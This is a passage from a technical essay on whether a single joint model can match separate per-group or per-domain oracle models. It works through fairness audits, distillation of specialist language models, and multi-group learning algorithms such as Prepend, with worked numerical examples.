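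Finally, the trade-off between groups may appear only at losses lower than the oracles reached. In the simulation by Cousins and colleagues, each group's loss is lowest at or very near its own true coefficients. These are 0.3, 0.1 or 0.2 depending on the group, so a single logistic regression can't minimize the loss for all three. Setting all the coefficients to 0.2 suits the smallest group and adds about 0.005 of excess loss for each of the others. With perfect oracles, this counts as a match at an ε of 0.01 but not at 0.001.

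Trained oracles can easily hide a conflict of this size. By a standard approximation, a logistic regression with 15 coefficients and n training examples has an expected excess loss of about 15/(2n). With 100 examples this is 0.075, fifteen times as large as the conflict. With 1,638 examples it is a little under 0.005, about as large as the conflict. As the developers collect more data and the oracles improve, a joint model that used to match them may stop matching, even though the groups have not changed.

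Cousins and colleagues describe a measure that avoids this problem, the *cost of coupling*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2018. It is the most that the groups' total loss can increase, on any data, when they share the best possible single model instead of each having its own best possible model. Overfitting can't affect it because it doesn't involve trained models. But it describes the worst case for a model class, so a positive value doesn't show that the groups in a particular dataset compete.

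### Can an extrapolation replace a witness?

Under US employment law, an employer whose hiring model favors one group may defend it by showing that it serves a business need. The person who brought the case then has to show that a less discriminatory alternative would serve that need as well. A trained model could serve as a witness that such an alternative exists, but the person may not be able to afford to train one. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to argue that the alternative exists without training a large model.

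The claimant trains small models with different penalties on the gap between two groups' average predictions, and plots each model's overall loss against its gap. The lowest points trace out the frontier for models of that size. Cen and colleagues derive a formula for this curve, which has the form

lowest loss at gap Δ = B(N, D) + S(Δ),

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training examples. The term S gives the curve its shape and stays the same for all sizes. The term B falls as N and D increase, so larger models have the same curve lower down. The claimant fits the formula's seven constants, for which as few as seven small models may be enough, and then puts in the size of the employer's model. If the employer's model lies well above the predicted curve, a better model of the same size should exist.

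The formula depends on strong assumptions, including that the best trained model falls short of the ideal one by the same amount for every version of the data that the derivation considers. It also assumes that the trained model's average prediction is off by the same amount for both groups, which is hard to accept when one group has much less data. Cen and colleagues tested the method only on artificial data, with 10,000 examples and 20 inputs. They used 100 penalties with three runs of each, so they trained far more than seven models. One set of constants fitted the frontiers for several model sizes fairly well, but they report that many other fits were possible. Predicting the frontier of a much larger model before anyone has trained it would be a harder test.

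The method can overstate the distance between the employer's model and the true frontier, although Cen and colleagues describe it as conservative, meaning that the true distance is at least as large as the method indicates. They reason that a search never finds models better than the best possible ones, and that the formula is an upper bound on the lowest loss. But overestimating the lowest loss for small models can lead to underestimating it for large ones. Suppose the lowest possible loss at some gap is 0.50 with 1 million parameters and 0.48 with 4 million, and that it falls towards a limit in proportion to 1/√N. With 100 million parameters it would be 0.464. Now suppose the claimant searches badly at the smallest size and finds only 0.53, but finds the true 0.48 at the next size. The improvement from scale then looks larger than it is, and the same formula predicts 0.44 for the large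 model. An employer whose model had a loss of 0.464 would wrongly appear to have ignored a better alternative.

The method also measures the gap between average predictions, which can be small even when the loss on one or both groups is high. Even a correct extrapolation therefore wouldn't show that a joint model can equal every oracle. Showing that would require deriving and testing a similar formula for the loss on each group.

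An extrapolation can't replace a witness, because it doesn't provide a model that anyone can test on new data from each group. It can still justify a search for such a model. Cen and colleagues say they don't know whether courts would accept their evidence as proof, but suggest that it could at least support a claimant's request for access to the employer's data and model. A convincing extrapolation would also lower the probability a developer assigns to a genuine frontier before searching. If it lowered that probability from 0.5 to 0.2, a failed search with a power of 0.3 would raise it only to 0.26, compared with 0.59 without the extrapolation.

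## Can a failed match be the fault of training?

When a search finds no match, researchers can check whether the training was at fault by changing only the training and keeping the architecture and oracles fixed. If another training method matches all the oracles, the original training was at fault. If it comes closer on every group but still doesn't match them all, at least part of the original shortfall was avoidable.

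### One network for three Atari games

Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind on Atari games (*Policy Distillation*, 2015). They started with agents that had each learned one game by reinforcement learning, using a network that estimates the future score after each possible action. They then trained a single network to play Freeway, Pong and Q*bert. It shared about 90% of its parameters between the games and was slightly larger than one agent's network (1.88 million parameters versus 1.69 million).

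In one version, the network learned all three games together by reinforcement learning. In two others, it imitated the single-game agents, a method that Rusu and colleagues call *policy distillation*. They recorded each agent's play and trained the network to predict either the agent's preferred action or a probability for every action, which they calculated from the agent's estimates. The table gives each score as a percentage of the single-game agent's.

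| Game | Joint reinforcement learning | Imitating the preferred action | Imitating the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 90.3 | 102.7 | 102.0 |
| Pong | 74.1 | 91.4 | 104.4 |
| Q*bert | 86.9 | 123.7 | 150.1 |
| Geometric mean | 83.5 | 105.1 | 116.9 |

A network of exactly this size could equal or beat all three agents, yet joint reinforcement learning fell short on every game. Someone who had tried only joint reinforcement learning might have concluded that the network was too small for all three games. Rusu and colleagues suspect that joint training failed because the games interfered with each other, had rewards on different scales, and made the estimates of future scores unstable. The result also depended on what the network imitated. The network that copied only the preferred action did better than the agents on average, but was still 9% short on Pong.

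A score of 150% on Q*bert also means the Q*bert agent was a weak oracle. When Rusu and colleagues distilled that agent alone into a network of the same design, the new network scored 155%. Compared with networks distilled from one game each, the best joint network reached about 99% on Freeway, 104% on Pong and 97% on Q*bert, which is a match within a tolerance of a few percent.

A distilled network four times as large as a single agent's did not match the agents across ten games. It averaged 89.3% of their scores, but only 31.8% on Space Invaders. Joint reinforcement learning did far worse, and in preliminary experiments it was no better than chance on most of the games.

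### How one student learns from several specialists

Developers of language models now use a descendant of this method, called *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*. It works like this:

1. Take a saved version of a model, called a checkpoint, and train a separate copy of it for each domain, such as mathematics or coding. These copies are the specialists.
2. Choose a starting point for the joint model, called the student. This is often the original checkpoint.
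3. Give the student a prompt from one of the domains and let it write its own response.
4. Run that domain's specialist over the student's response. At each token (a word or part of a word), this gives the probabilities that the specialist would have assigned to the next token.
5. Adjust the student so that its own probabilities move towards the specialist's.
6. Repeat with new prompts and new responses from all the domains.

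The term "on-policy" refers to step 3, where the student learns from its own responses instead of the specialist's. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes how its developers combined twelve specialists into one model, gives the reason. A student that learns only from the specialists' responses gets no guidance about the situations its own mistakes lead to. For example, if a student makes an algebra mistake that the mathematics specialist never makes, the specialist's solutions won't show how to recover from it.

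The loss in step 5 is usually the *reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If the student gives the next token v the probability p(v), and the specialist gives it q(v), the loss at that point in the response is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v)·log(p(v)/q(v)),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose that there are only two possible tokens, and that the student gives each a probability of 0.5 while the specialist gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The loss is then 0.5·log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

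A method that needs less computation uses only the token the student wrote. In the example, this gives −0.59 for one token and 1.61 for the other. The average is still 0.51, but each single value is a poor estimate of it. *Motif 3* (2026) used this method to combine seven specialists and switched off all rewards for correct answers at this stage, so the student learned only from the specialists' probabilities.

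If the student has the same architecture and size as each specialist, comparing its score in each domain with that domain's specialist is an oracle-matching test. Researchers can repeat the test with different training methods.

### Six specialists and one student

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, did this with ten earlier methods and a new one. They further trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and made six specialists from the result. They then tried to combine the six into one student of the same size.

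They measure success by the share of the specialists' average gain that the student recovers:

recovery = (student's average − starting average) / (specialists' average − starting average).

The starting checkpoint averaged 70.10 points over the six capabilities and the specialists averaged 73.67. The scale from 0% to 100% therefore covers only 3.57 points, so differences between methods look larger as percentages than in points. The table shows some of the results, along with each student's largest shortfall, in points, against any specialist.

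| Method | Recovery | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' correct responses | 10.7% | 5.10 |
| Averaging the weights of all the models | 24.1% | 4.82 |
| Basic multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 30.0% | 5.30 |
| TIES, a more careful way of merging weights | 42.3% | 4.07 |
| IM-MOPD, the best earlier method | 79.8% | 1.65 |
| New recipe, before refinement | 91.3% | 2.46 |
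| New recipe, complete | 97.0% | 0.77 |

All the training methods used the same pool of prompts and the same number of updates. The new recipe still has a slight advantage, because it repeats prompts that the student got wrong and so generates more responses per update. Without the repeats and the final refinement stage, it recovers 85.3%, still more than any earlier method.

The new recipe starts from the averaged weights of the original checkpoint and the six specialists. It trains mostly on prompts that a specialist can solve and the original checkpoint can't. Every specialist gets equal weight in the loss, regardless of the length of its responses. A frozen copy of the averaged model acts as a seventh teacher to stop the student from drifting too far from its starting point.

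Liang and colleagues also changed these parts one at a time. Recovery fell from 91.3% before refinement to 71.4% when the student started from the original checkpoint, 77.4% with randomly chosen prompts, 60.8% without the frozen copy, and 60.7% when they averaged the loss over all tokens. Averaging over all tokens gives more weight to domains with long responses. The starting model's responses averaged 5,400 tokens for business tasks that use tools and 1,100 for perception (understanding images and videos), so with equal numbers of prompts, the business tasks would have about 30% of the weight and perception 6%. But the score on the business tasks fell to 71.28, below the 72.90 that the model had before any distillation. Simply giving a struggling group more weight may therefore not help it.

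The training loss was also an unreliable guide. Random prompts led to a lower distillation loss than selected ones, probably because the student and the specialists already agreed on most of the random prompts.

### Why 97% is not a match

The 97% is an average over the six capabilities. Their separate scores are:

| Capability | Starting checkpoint | Specialist | Final student | Student minus specialist |
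|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 71.70 | 75.73 | 75.60 | −0.13 |
| Perception | 59.30 | 61.63 | 62.90 | +1.27 |
| Business tasks with tools | 72.90 | 74.56 | 74.30 | −0.26 |
| Business understanding | 76.94 | 81.33 | 80.90 | −0.43 |
| General reasoning | 75.26 | 79.22 | 78.90 | −0.32 |
| Domain reasoning | 64.50 | 69.57 | 68.80 | −0.77 |

The student trails five of the six specialists. If we take the scores at face value, it matches them within a tolerance of 1 point but not 0.5. The average understates these shortfalls because the student's surplus on perception offsets them. If perception counted only up to the specialist's score, recovery would be 91%.

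Ranking methods by average recovery can also put them in the wrong order for an oracle-matching test. Before refinement, the new recipe recovered much more of the average gain than IM-MOPD, but its largest shortfall was 2.46 points, compared with 1.65 for IM-MOPD.

In a second experiment with a smaller model and five specialists, Liang and colleagues report a recovery of 97.5%. The student beat the tool-use specialist by 2.6 points but trailed the medical specialist by 3.4, recovering only about 70% of the medical specialist's gain.

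The specialists may not be the best oracles either. The student produced by TIES merging scored 83.06 on business understanding, 1.73 points above the specialist in that area. The final student scored 2.16 points below the merged student.

### A trade-off that better training reduced

Before refinement, the student was close to every specialist except the one for general reasoning. Liang and colleagues tried several ways to close this gap. The most successful averaged the student's weights with that specialist's, then trained the result for ten more updates with different sets of teachers. In each case, a frozen copy of the unrefined student taught the remaining domains.

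| Refinement | General reasoning | Domain reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.76 | 69.69 |
| Only the general-reasoning specialist teaches | 79.22 | 67.20 |
| All six specialists teach | 78.59 | 68.04 |
| The general- and domain-reasoning specialists teach | 78.90 | 68.80 |

At least part of the apparent conflict between general and domain reasoning was due to the choice of teachers. Using the two reasoning specialists gave better results on both capabilities than using all six. Some trade-off remained, since domain reasoning was still 0.89 points lower than before refinement. Without the last row, the results would look like a frontier, because each gain in general reasoning comes with a loss of similar size in domain reasoning.

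### Starting from a merged model

In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied five specialists that all came from one Qwen model for images and text. They compared three joint models of the same size. The first was the original model fine-tuned on pooled data from all five domains. The second was a *merge*, made by adding roughly a fifth of each specialist's weight changes to the original model, with some of the changes dropped at random and the rest scaled up. The third was the same merge after 50 updates of multi-teacher distillation.

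| Domain | Specialist | Pooled data | Merge | Merge and 50 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | 72.9 | 64.7 | 67.5 | 71.0 |
| Questions about images | 66.4 | 59.7 | 62.3 | 64.9 |
| Documents and charts | 79.6 | 76.0 | 77.0 | 77.8 |
| Finding items on a screen | 79.7 | 77.3 | 77.0 | 78.3 |
| Spatial tasks for robots | 56.0 | 51.5 | 54.3 | 57.1 |
| Average | 70.9 | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.8 |

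The model trained on pooled data trails the specialist in every domain, by between 2.4 and 8.2 points. The model in the last column is the same size and beats the pooled model in all five domains, so the pooled model wasn't on the Pareto frontier. Combining five skills in one model therefore can't explain the whole gap between the pooled model and the specialists.

The specialists had a stage of reinforcement learning that the pooled model did not, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of pooling. The document specialist started as the pooled model, and reinforcement learning on documents alone raised its score on science and mathematics by 6.8 points and improved its results in every other domain except finding items on a screen.

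The original model averaged 58.1, so merging and 50 updates together closed 92% of the gap to the specialists. Most of this gain came from the merge, which needed no further training. When Chang and colleagues applied the same distillation method to the original model instead, it took 200 updates to reach the score the merged model had before any updates.

The final model still fails to match within a tolerance of 1 point. It is 1.4 to 1.9 points short in four domains, whereas retesting the same model changes a domain's score by at most 0.7. More training didn't help, as the average score stayed between 69.4 and 69.7 up to update 200 even though the distillation loss kept falling. Giving more of the prompts to the domains that were furthest behind raised the score on image questions from 64.9 to 65.7, but the score on science and mathematics fell from 71.0 to 70.0 even though that domain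 also got a larger share. The remaining gap may reflect a real conflict between domains or a limit of this training method.

The two experiments gave different results about which training choices matter. Chang and colleagues averaged the loss over all tokens, which was one of the most damaging choices in Liang and colleagues' experiment. Chang and colleagues also found that an existing method did slightly better without its mechanisms for balancing the domains. Developers therefore can't assume that a method which worked for one set of specialists will find a match for another.

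### An objective that prefers to fail both groups

The examples so far show that training can miss good joint models, but they don't show how. *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which the training objective itself gives a bad model a better score than a perfect one.

There are two prompts, 0 and 1, and each is a group. The model answers with two digits, and the answer is correct if the second digit equals the prompt. The model is so simple that its second digit can depend only on the first, so the first digit has to carry the information about the prompt. One witness is the model that copies the prompt into the first digit and the first digit into the second, which makes it always correct.

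Each specialist has to handle only one prompt. The specialist for prompt 0 always ends its answer with 0, so the first digit doesn't matter. It chooses that digit at random and so answers 00 and 10 equally often. Similarly, the specialist for prompt 1 answers 01 and 11 equally often.

Suppose developers fine-tune a joint model on these answers in the usual way, by maximizing the answers' probability. In the combined data, the second digit is 0 or 1 equally often, whatever the first digit is. The model that fits best chooses both digits at random. Its loss is log 4, or about 1.39, and it is right only half the time on each prompt. The copying model has an infinite loss because it never answers 10 to prompt 0, while the specialist does so half the time.

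Changing the groups' weights would make this look even more like a genuine frontier. If prompt 0 has a share w of the total weight, the best-fitting model ends its output with 0 with probability w, whatever the prompt. It is right with probability w on prompt 0 and 1 − w on prompt 1. A developer who tried many values of w would find that every gain for one group comes with an equal loss for the other, even though the class contains a model that is always right on both prompts.

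On-policy distillation ranks the two models the other way around. Because the random model sometimes answers 01 to prompt 0, which the specialist never does, its loss is infinite, while the copying model's is log 2, or about 0.69. But this method can also fail if the student starts badly. If the second digit could be any of many symbols, an untrained student would almost never produce a 0 or a 1, so it would learn which wrong symbols to avoid but not which ones are right. In a simulation by Wang and colleagues, fine-tuning alone reached an average reward of 0.5, on-policy distillation alone 0, and fine-tuning followed by on-policy distillation the maximum of 1.

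They then tried the same two phases on real language models, with four tasks: customer service for an airline and for a telecom company, Sudoku, and the code-breaking game Mastermind. The table shows how often, in percent, an 8-billion-parameter model would succeed in all four attempts at the same problem.

| Task | Specialist | Fine-tuning only | Fine-tuning, then joint reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning, then on-policy distillation |
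|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 33.6 | 31.3 | 34.1 | 33.2 |
| Telecom | 67.8 | 64.9 | 54.9 | 69.4 |
| Sudoku | 73.7 | 77.5 | 84.6 | 81.0 |
| Mastermind | 38.7 | 39.6 | 48.0 | 43.1 |

Joint reinforcement learning improved performance on both games but scored 12.9 points below the specialist on telecom, which could be mistaken for a conflict between games and customer service. Its training was also unstable, and the table shows the best model before it collapsed. With on-policy distillation in the second phase, the same architecture was at most 0.4 points below the specialist on any task, which is a match on this measure if the tolerance is 0.5 points. But for success in a single attempt, the model scored 51.4% on the airline task and the specialist scored 53.5%, so whether the model matches depends on which loss the developers chose beforehand.

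Merging worked well for Chang and colleagues but failed badly for Wang and colleagues. When Wang and colleagues averaged the weights of all four specialists, the success rate for a single attempt at the telecom task fell from the telecom specialist's 85.9% to 0.1%. The airline specialist had moved much further from the original weights than the two game specialists had, and it dominated the average.

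A further experiment supports the explanation in the toy example. With only the airline and telecom tasks, fine-tuning on the specialists' responses left the model 9.9 points short on telecom. Wang and colleagues then removed the tokens to which their successful joint model assigned a clearly lower probability than the specialist did, about 18% of the total, and added more data to make up for them. The shortfall dropped to 0.8 points, although the architecture and the fine-tuning method had not changed. The specialists' responses seem to have contained several incompatible ways of doing the tasks, and the model had been trained to reproduce all of them. This fix is impractical because it requires a joint model that already succeeds.

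### What DeepSeek-V4 changed

Large developers have adopted on-policy distillation too. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its models of that name, describes how the company trained separate specialists for domains such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, first with fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then used on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists, which entirely replaced the mixed-domain reinforcement learning stage it had used for its previous model.

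The student minimizes

L = Σ w_i · KL(student‖specialist i),

where the weights w_i reflect how important each specialist is. If the student could reproduce every specialist exactly in its own domain, every term would be zero and the weights would make no difference. They matter only when the student falls short somewhere. DeepSeek calculates the divergence over all possible tokens, because it found that estimates from single tokens were noisy and often made training unstable.

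According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this method largely avoids the loss of performance that often comes with merging weights or with mixed reinforcement learning. But its benchmark results don't test this, because they only compare the finished models with other companies' models, and different sizes and settings of DeepSeek-V4 with each other. For example, on a benchmark of olympiad mathematics, the largest model scored 89.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 91.4%. An oracle-matching test would need the score of DeepSeek's own mathematics specialist. To show that distillation was better than the mixed reinforcement learning it replaced, DeepSeek would also have to train a model with the older method from the same starting point. Its decision to switch suggests that distillation worked well in practice, but not that the student matches its specialists.

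### Ten methods without a match

Suppose an observer has the six specialists from Liang and colleagues and the ten earlier methods, and sets a tolerance of 1 point. All ten methods fail, because each leaves the student at least 1.65 points behind the specialist in general reasoning and at least 1.02 points behind in business tasks with tools. The methods are also quite varied. Three of them merge weights, two train on the specialists' responses, and five are forms of on-policy distillation. The observer could reasonably call this a thorough search and report a frontier between general reasoning and the other capabilities.

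That report would have been wrong. With the same architecture and specialists, the new recipe falls short by at most 0.77 points, so it passes at this tolerance if noise in the scores is negligible. The ten failures were also less independent than they seemed, because all seven methods that involved training chose their prompts at random. Random prompts alone lowered the new recipe's recovery by 13.9 percentage points.

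With a tolerance of 0.5 points, the new recipe also fails. Anyone who then reported a frontier at that level would be relying on eleven failed methods instead of ten, and a twelfth might still succeed.

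## Can a failed match be the fault of the architecture?

Even perfect training can't find a match that the architecture is unable to express. Rothblum and Yona describe a simple case with two groups. Each has its own *hyperplane* that separates positive from negative outcomes with very few errors, but no single hyperplane works for both. (A hyperplane is the boundary that a linear model draws. With two inputs, it is a straight line.)

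Suppose a hospital has two test results, x and y, for each patient, and in both groups the results are spread evenly over a disc centered on zero. Patients in group S fall ill exactly when x is above zero, and patients in group T exactly when y is above zero. The oracle for S is the vertical line x = 0, the oracle for T is the horizontal line y = 0, and neither makes any errors on its own group.

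The joint model is linear, and it can read which group a patient belongs to:

score = b + p·x + q·y + r·(T),

where "T" is 1 for patients in group T and 0 for everyone else. The last term can shift the line for group T but can't turn it, so the two groups' lines are always parallel. The best lines run through the center of the disc. Each misclassifies a share of the group equal to its angle from that group's ideal line, divided by 180 degrees.

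| Angle from S's ideal line | Errors in S | Errors in T |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0% | 50% |
| 30° | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| 45° | 25% | 25% |
| 90° | 50% | 0% |

The model can improve for one group only by getting worse for the other. Reweighting doesn't help, because training picks the ideal line of whichever group has more weight. If S makes up 10% of the patients and every patient has equal weight, the model is 95% accurate overall but no better than chance for S. *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* (Deng and Hsu, 2024) uses the same figures to illustrate how a good average can hide poor results for one group.

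Two more terms remove the trade-off:

score = x − x·(T) + y·(T).

This equals x for group S and y for group T, so the model matches both oracles. The conflict came from the form of the model, as it did with the missing sex-by-age term in the four-group example.

### When groups overlap

The new score applies the oracle for each patient's group, which is possible because the groups are disjoint and the model can tell them apart. When groups overlap, two oracles may disagree about people who are in both groups. Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* that the original class may then contain no match.

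A small example from Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026), in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, has this problem. In a medical version, there are three kinds of patient:

| Patients | Share of all patients | Share who fall ill |
|---|---|---|
| Younger, at the clinic | 25% | 0% |
| Older, elsewhere | 25% | 100% |
| Older, at the clinic | 50% | 60% |

The two groups are the clinic's patients and the older patients. The original class contains only two models, one that predicts "ill" for everyone and one that predicts "healthy" for everyone. The oracle for the clinic's patients is "healthy", which is wrong for 40% of them. The oracle for older patients is "ill", which is wrong for 26.7% of them. Neither model matches both oracles, and the oracles disagree about half of all patients.

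One solution is to fit a separate model to every combination of memberships. That works for the three combinations here, but 20 overlapping groups can produce more than a million combinations, most of them with very little data. Sun and colleagues prove that this method's excess loss can grow with the square root of the number of groups. For the best methods, it grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number. With 1,000 groups, these factors are about 32 and 2.6.

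Another solution is to let the oracles of all the groups a person belongs to vote. Tosh and Hsu prove in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* that this works if every group has a perfect model in the class. Otherwise, it can fail badly. In one case with three groups and two models, every possible vote has an excess loss above 0.25 on at least one group.

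### Why a match exists outside the class

If the loss on a group is the average of its members' losses, and the inputs determine who is in each group, the Bayes optimal predictor always matches, because no oracle does better on any input. (The argument fails for some losses that aren't averages of this kind.)

This doesn't tell developers how to find the predictor, since they would need to know the chance of illness for every combination of inputs. *Multi-group learning* is the study of how to find a match with limited data, where the benchmark for each group is the lowest loss that any model in a class H achieves on that group. For averaged losses, several algorithms provably find a match by allowing predictors outside H, as long as neither H nor the collection of groups is too complex.

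### How Prepend works

The simplest of these algorithms is *Prepend*, which Tosh and Hsu introduced. It builds a list of rules of the form "if the person is in group g, use model h". To make a prediction, it goes down the list and uses the first rule that applies.

1. Start with the model from H that has the lowest overall loss, and use it for everyone.
2. Look for a group g and a model h in H such that h has a lower loss on g than the current list does, by at least the tolerance.
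3. If there is such a pair, put the rule "if in g, use h" at the front of the list and return to step 2.
4. If there is none, stop.

In the clinic example, the algorithm starts with "ill" for everyone and makes two updates. The table shows the error rates after each one.

| List of rules | Clinic's patients | Older patients | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone: ill | 60.0% | 26.7% | 45% |
| Clinic: healthy; everyone else: ill | 40.0% | 40.0% | 30% |
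| Older: ill; clinic: healthy; everyone else: ill | 26.7% | 26.7% | 20% |

The first update helps the clinic's patients and hurts the older patients. The second repairs that damage without hurting the clinic's patients, whose error rate ends up well below their own oracle's. This happens because their oracle has to give every patient at the clinic the same answer, while the list can separate the older patients from the younger ones.

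The order of the rules matters. If 40% of the older patients at the clinic fell ill instead of 60%, the clinic's rule would have to come first. Tosh and Hsu prove that the order cannot, in general, be worked out in advance from the size of each group and each model's loss on it. They construct two situations in which all of these numbers are the same, but every list has an excess loss of at least 1/8 on some group in at least one of them. Prepend avoids the problem by measuring the current list's loss before every update.

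### Why Prepend stops

The algorithm can't cycle, even though an update can hurt a group that an earlier one helped, because each update lowers the loss over the whole population. The number of updates in a bias bounty is limited for the same reason. If a group makes up 0.1 of the population and its loss falls by 0.05, the total loss falls by 0.005. If the total loss is between 0 and 1 and every update lowers it by at least that much, there can be at most 200 updates. With a starting loss of 0.45, as in the clinic example, there can be at most 90.

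When the algorithm stops, no model in H beats the list on any group by the tolerance or more, which is what a match requires. This holds exactly on the training data and up to sampling error on new data.

The final list can also have far fewer rules than there were updates. If a group gets a second rule, the newer rule comes before the older one and covers everyone in the group, so the older one never applies and developers can delete it. The list therefore needs at most one rule per group, plus the model for everyone else.

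However, step 2 can be difficult. Okoroafor proves that finding the best pair of a group and a model can be NP-hard (so no efficient method exists unless P = NP), even when it is easy to find the best group for a given model and the best model for a given group. Alternating between the two easy searches can get stuck on a pair that isn't the best. If developers use such a shortcut and find no improvement, they can't conclude that the list is a match.

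### How much data a match needs

Let γ be the share of the population in the smallest group. The next table shows how the amount of data that provably suffices grows as ε and γ shrink. The last column is only for comparing the rows. To get actual sample sizes, you would have to multiply each number by a constant and by a term for the complexity of the groups and models. For Prepend, the constant alone is more than 42,000.

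| Method | Data grows with | At ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepend | 1/(ε³γ²) | 800,000 |
| Sleeping experts | 1/(ε²γ) | 4,000 |
| Okoroafor's general method | 1/(ε²γ²) | 40,000 |
| Okoroafor's method for few groups per person | 1/(ε²γ) | 4,000 |
| Sleeping experts, if every group has a perfect model | 1/(εγ) | 200 |

Tosh and Hsu also proposed the *sleeping experts* method, which treats each group-model pair as an expert. The algorithm goes through the training examples one by one. An expert is awake when the current example belongs to its group, and the algorithm gives more weight to experts that do well while awake. The method needs much less data than Prepend, but it must keep a weight for every pair, which is impossible when there are infinitely many models. Its predictions are also partly random.

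In October 2026, Okoroafor removed the need to list every pair. The general method calls a training subroutine that finds the best pair for a given set of weighted examples, and it needs about

(d_G + d_H)/ε²

examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d_G and d_H are the *VC dimensions* of the groups and the models. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane it is 3. Okoroafor also proves a matching lower bound under mild conditions on the two classes: no method can manage with substantially less data, even with unlimited computing power.

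In this result, ε limits each group's excess loss multiplied by its share of the population. To guarantee an ordinary excess loss of at most 0.05 for a group with a share of 0.1, developers must set ε to 0.005. This is why the table includes an extra factor of 1/γ. If each person belongs to only a few groups and developers can list them, a second method by Okoroafor avoids this factor. It also needs only a subroutine that trains models, so it doesn't have to search over pairs.

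Much of the difficulty comes from people who belong to more than one group. In Sun and colleagues' original version of the clinic example, people in both groups fall ill slightly more or slightly less than half the time. Finding the right answer for them takes a lot of data, even though a little is enough to find the best oracle for each group as a whole. Sun and colleagues prove that any method's excess loss then shrinks only with the square root of the amount of data, so halving it takes four times as many examples. A developer with little data could therefore miss a match that exists, even with a suitable architecture.

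### A test on census data

Deng and Hsu compared joint models with specialists on twelve datasets from the US census. The models predicted whether people had a job, earned more than $50,000 or had public health insurance. Deng and Hsu divided people into groups by one attribute after another, such as race, then sex, then age, so any two groups were either disjoint or nested.

For groups like these, a simpler algorithm than Prepend needs about as little data as sleeping experts. It builds a tree of models, starting with one model for everyone and moving from larger groups to smaller ones. A smaller group gets its own model only if that model beats the larger group's model by a set margin.

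Across the datasets, the tree consistently did about as well as or better than both a single joint model and each group's own specialist. Its advantage was greatest when the models were very simple, such as decision trees only two splits deep. It was smallest for random forests and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees. We would expect this pattern if simple architectures caused much of the trade-off, since a flexible model can already treat groups differently when that helps. Deng and Hsu suggest that gains on some datasets may also have been small because the models were already close to the lowest achievable error.

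A flexible architecture wasn't always enough, though. When predicting employment in California, a tree of logistic regressions had a lower error than a single random forest on almost all groups.

### Is the combined predictor still one model?

A developer could object that these algorithms solve a different problem. The original aim was to find one model of a certain size that serves every group, but the algorithms produce a collection of models with instructions for choosing between them.

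The collection can be very large. If there are 1,000 groups and each model has a million parameters, a Prepend list can have about a billion parameters. The predictor from Okoroafor's general method stores n² group-model pairs for n training examples, so 10,000 examples produce 100 million pairs. In Deng and Hsu's experiment on employment in California, the tree mostly used separate models for the smallest groups, so it was close to a bundle of specialists. For income in California, the tree used the model for everyone, or for a whole racial group, in many places where it could have used a more specialized one.

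The combined predictor must also be able to tell which groups a person belongs to, in training and in use. Deng and Hsu note that this may not be allowed for privacy or legal reasons. In the disc example, groups S and T need opposite answers on half of the disc. A model that can't tell the groups apart is wrong about one of them at every point there, so the two error rates add up to at least 50 percentage points, however large the model is. A hospital that isn't allowed to use group membership would therefore face a real trade-off between the groups.

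The objection is correct about models of a fixed size. The theorems guarantee a match only for a predictor that can read group membership and is large enough to hold the rules and the models they refer to. They don't establish whether a smaller predictor can match. Sometimes a much smaller one can. In the disc example, the linear model can match with two extra terms but not without them.

The theorems show that, with averaged losses and readable groups, the data alone never force a joint model to do worse on any group than the best model in H for that group. If a joint model of fixed size doesn't match those models, the cause must be a restriction on its inputs, form or size, or a failure of training.

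A developer can use this to narrow down the cause of a failed match. Suppose a joint network falls short of its oracles, but a Prepend list made from networks of the same size matches them on new data. The developer can then distill the list into a single network of that size. If this network matches the oracles, the original training was at fault, but if it also falls short, the cause could still be either the training or the architecture. To show that the architecture was at fault, the developer would need an argument about the network like the one about parallel lines in the disc example.

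## When can it be proved that no model at all can match?

The multi-group theorems guarantee that a model of unlimited size can match if the loss is an average over each group's members and the inputs show who belongs to which group. Any proof that no model at all can match therefore needs a case where one of these conditions fails.

### Identical inputs and opposite answers

Suppose two hospitals record the same blood test in opposite ways. Hospital S enters 1 for an abnormal result, and hospital T enters 1 for a normal one. At both hospitals, half the patients have an abnormal result, and those are exactly the patients who are ill. Each hospital's oracle makes no errors.

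A joint model that receives only the entry must treat all patients with a 1 alike. If it predicts "ill" for them with probability p, its error rate among them is 1 − p at S and p at T. These two rates add up to 1, as do the rates for patients with a 0. The overall error rates at the two hospitals therefore add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more, whatever the model's architecture, size or training.

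The proof assumes that the inputs are identical and that the joint model doesn't receive the hospital's name as an input. The oracles didn't receive it either, but they didn't need it, because the developers trained each oracle on a single hospital's data and use it only there. If the joint model receives the hospital's name, it can reverse T's entries and match both oracles.

Real inputs rarely reverse their meaning so completely. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, give the example of a lender who knows how often people change address. Frequent moves may be a good sign among people with high incomes, who mostly move for new opportunities, and a bad sign among people with low incomes, who mostly move because of evictions. For illustration, suppose half of each group moves often, and the following shares repay their loans:

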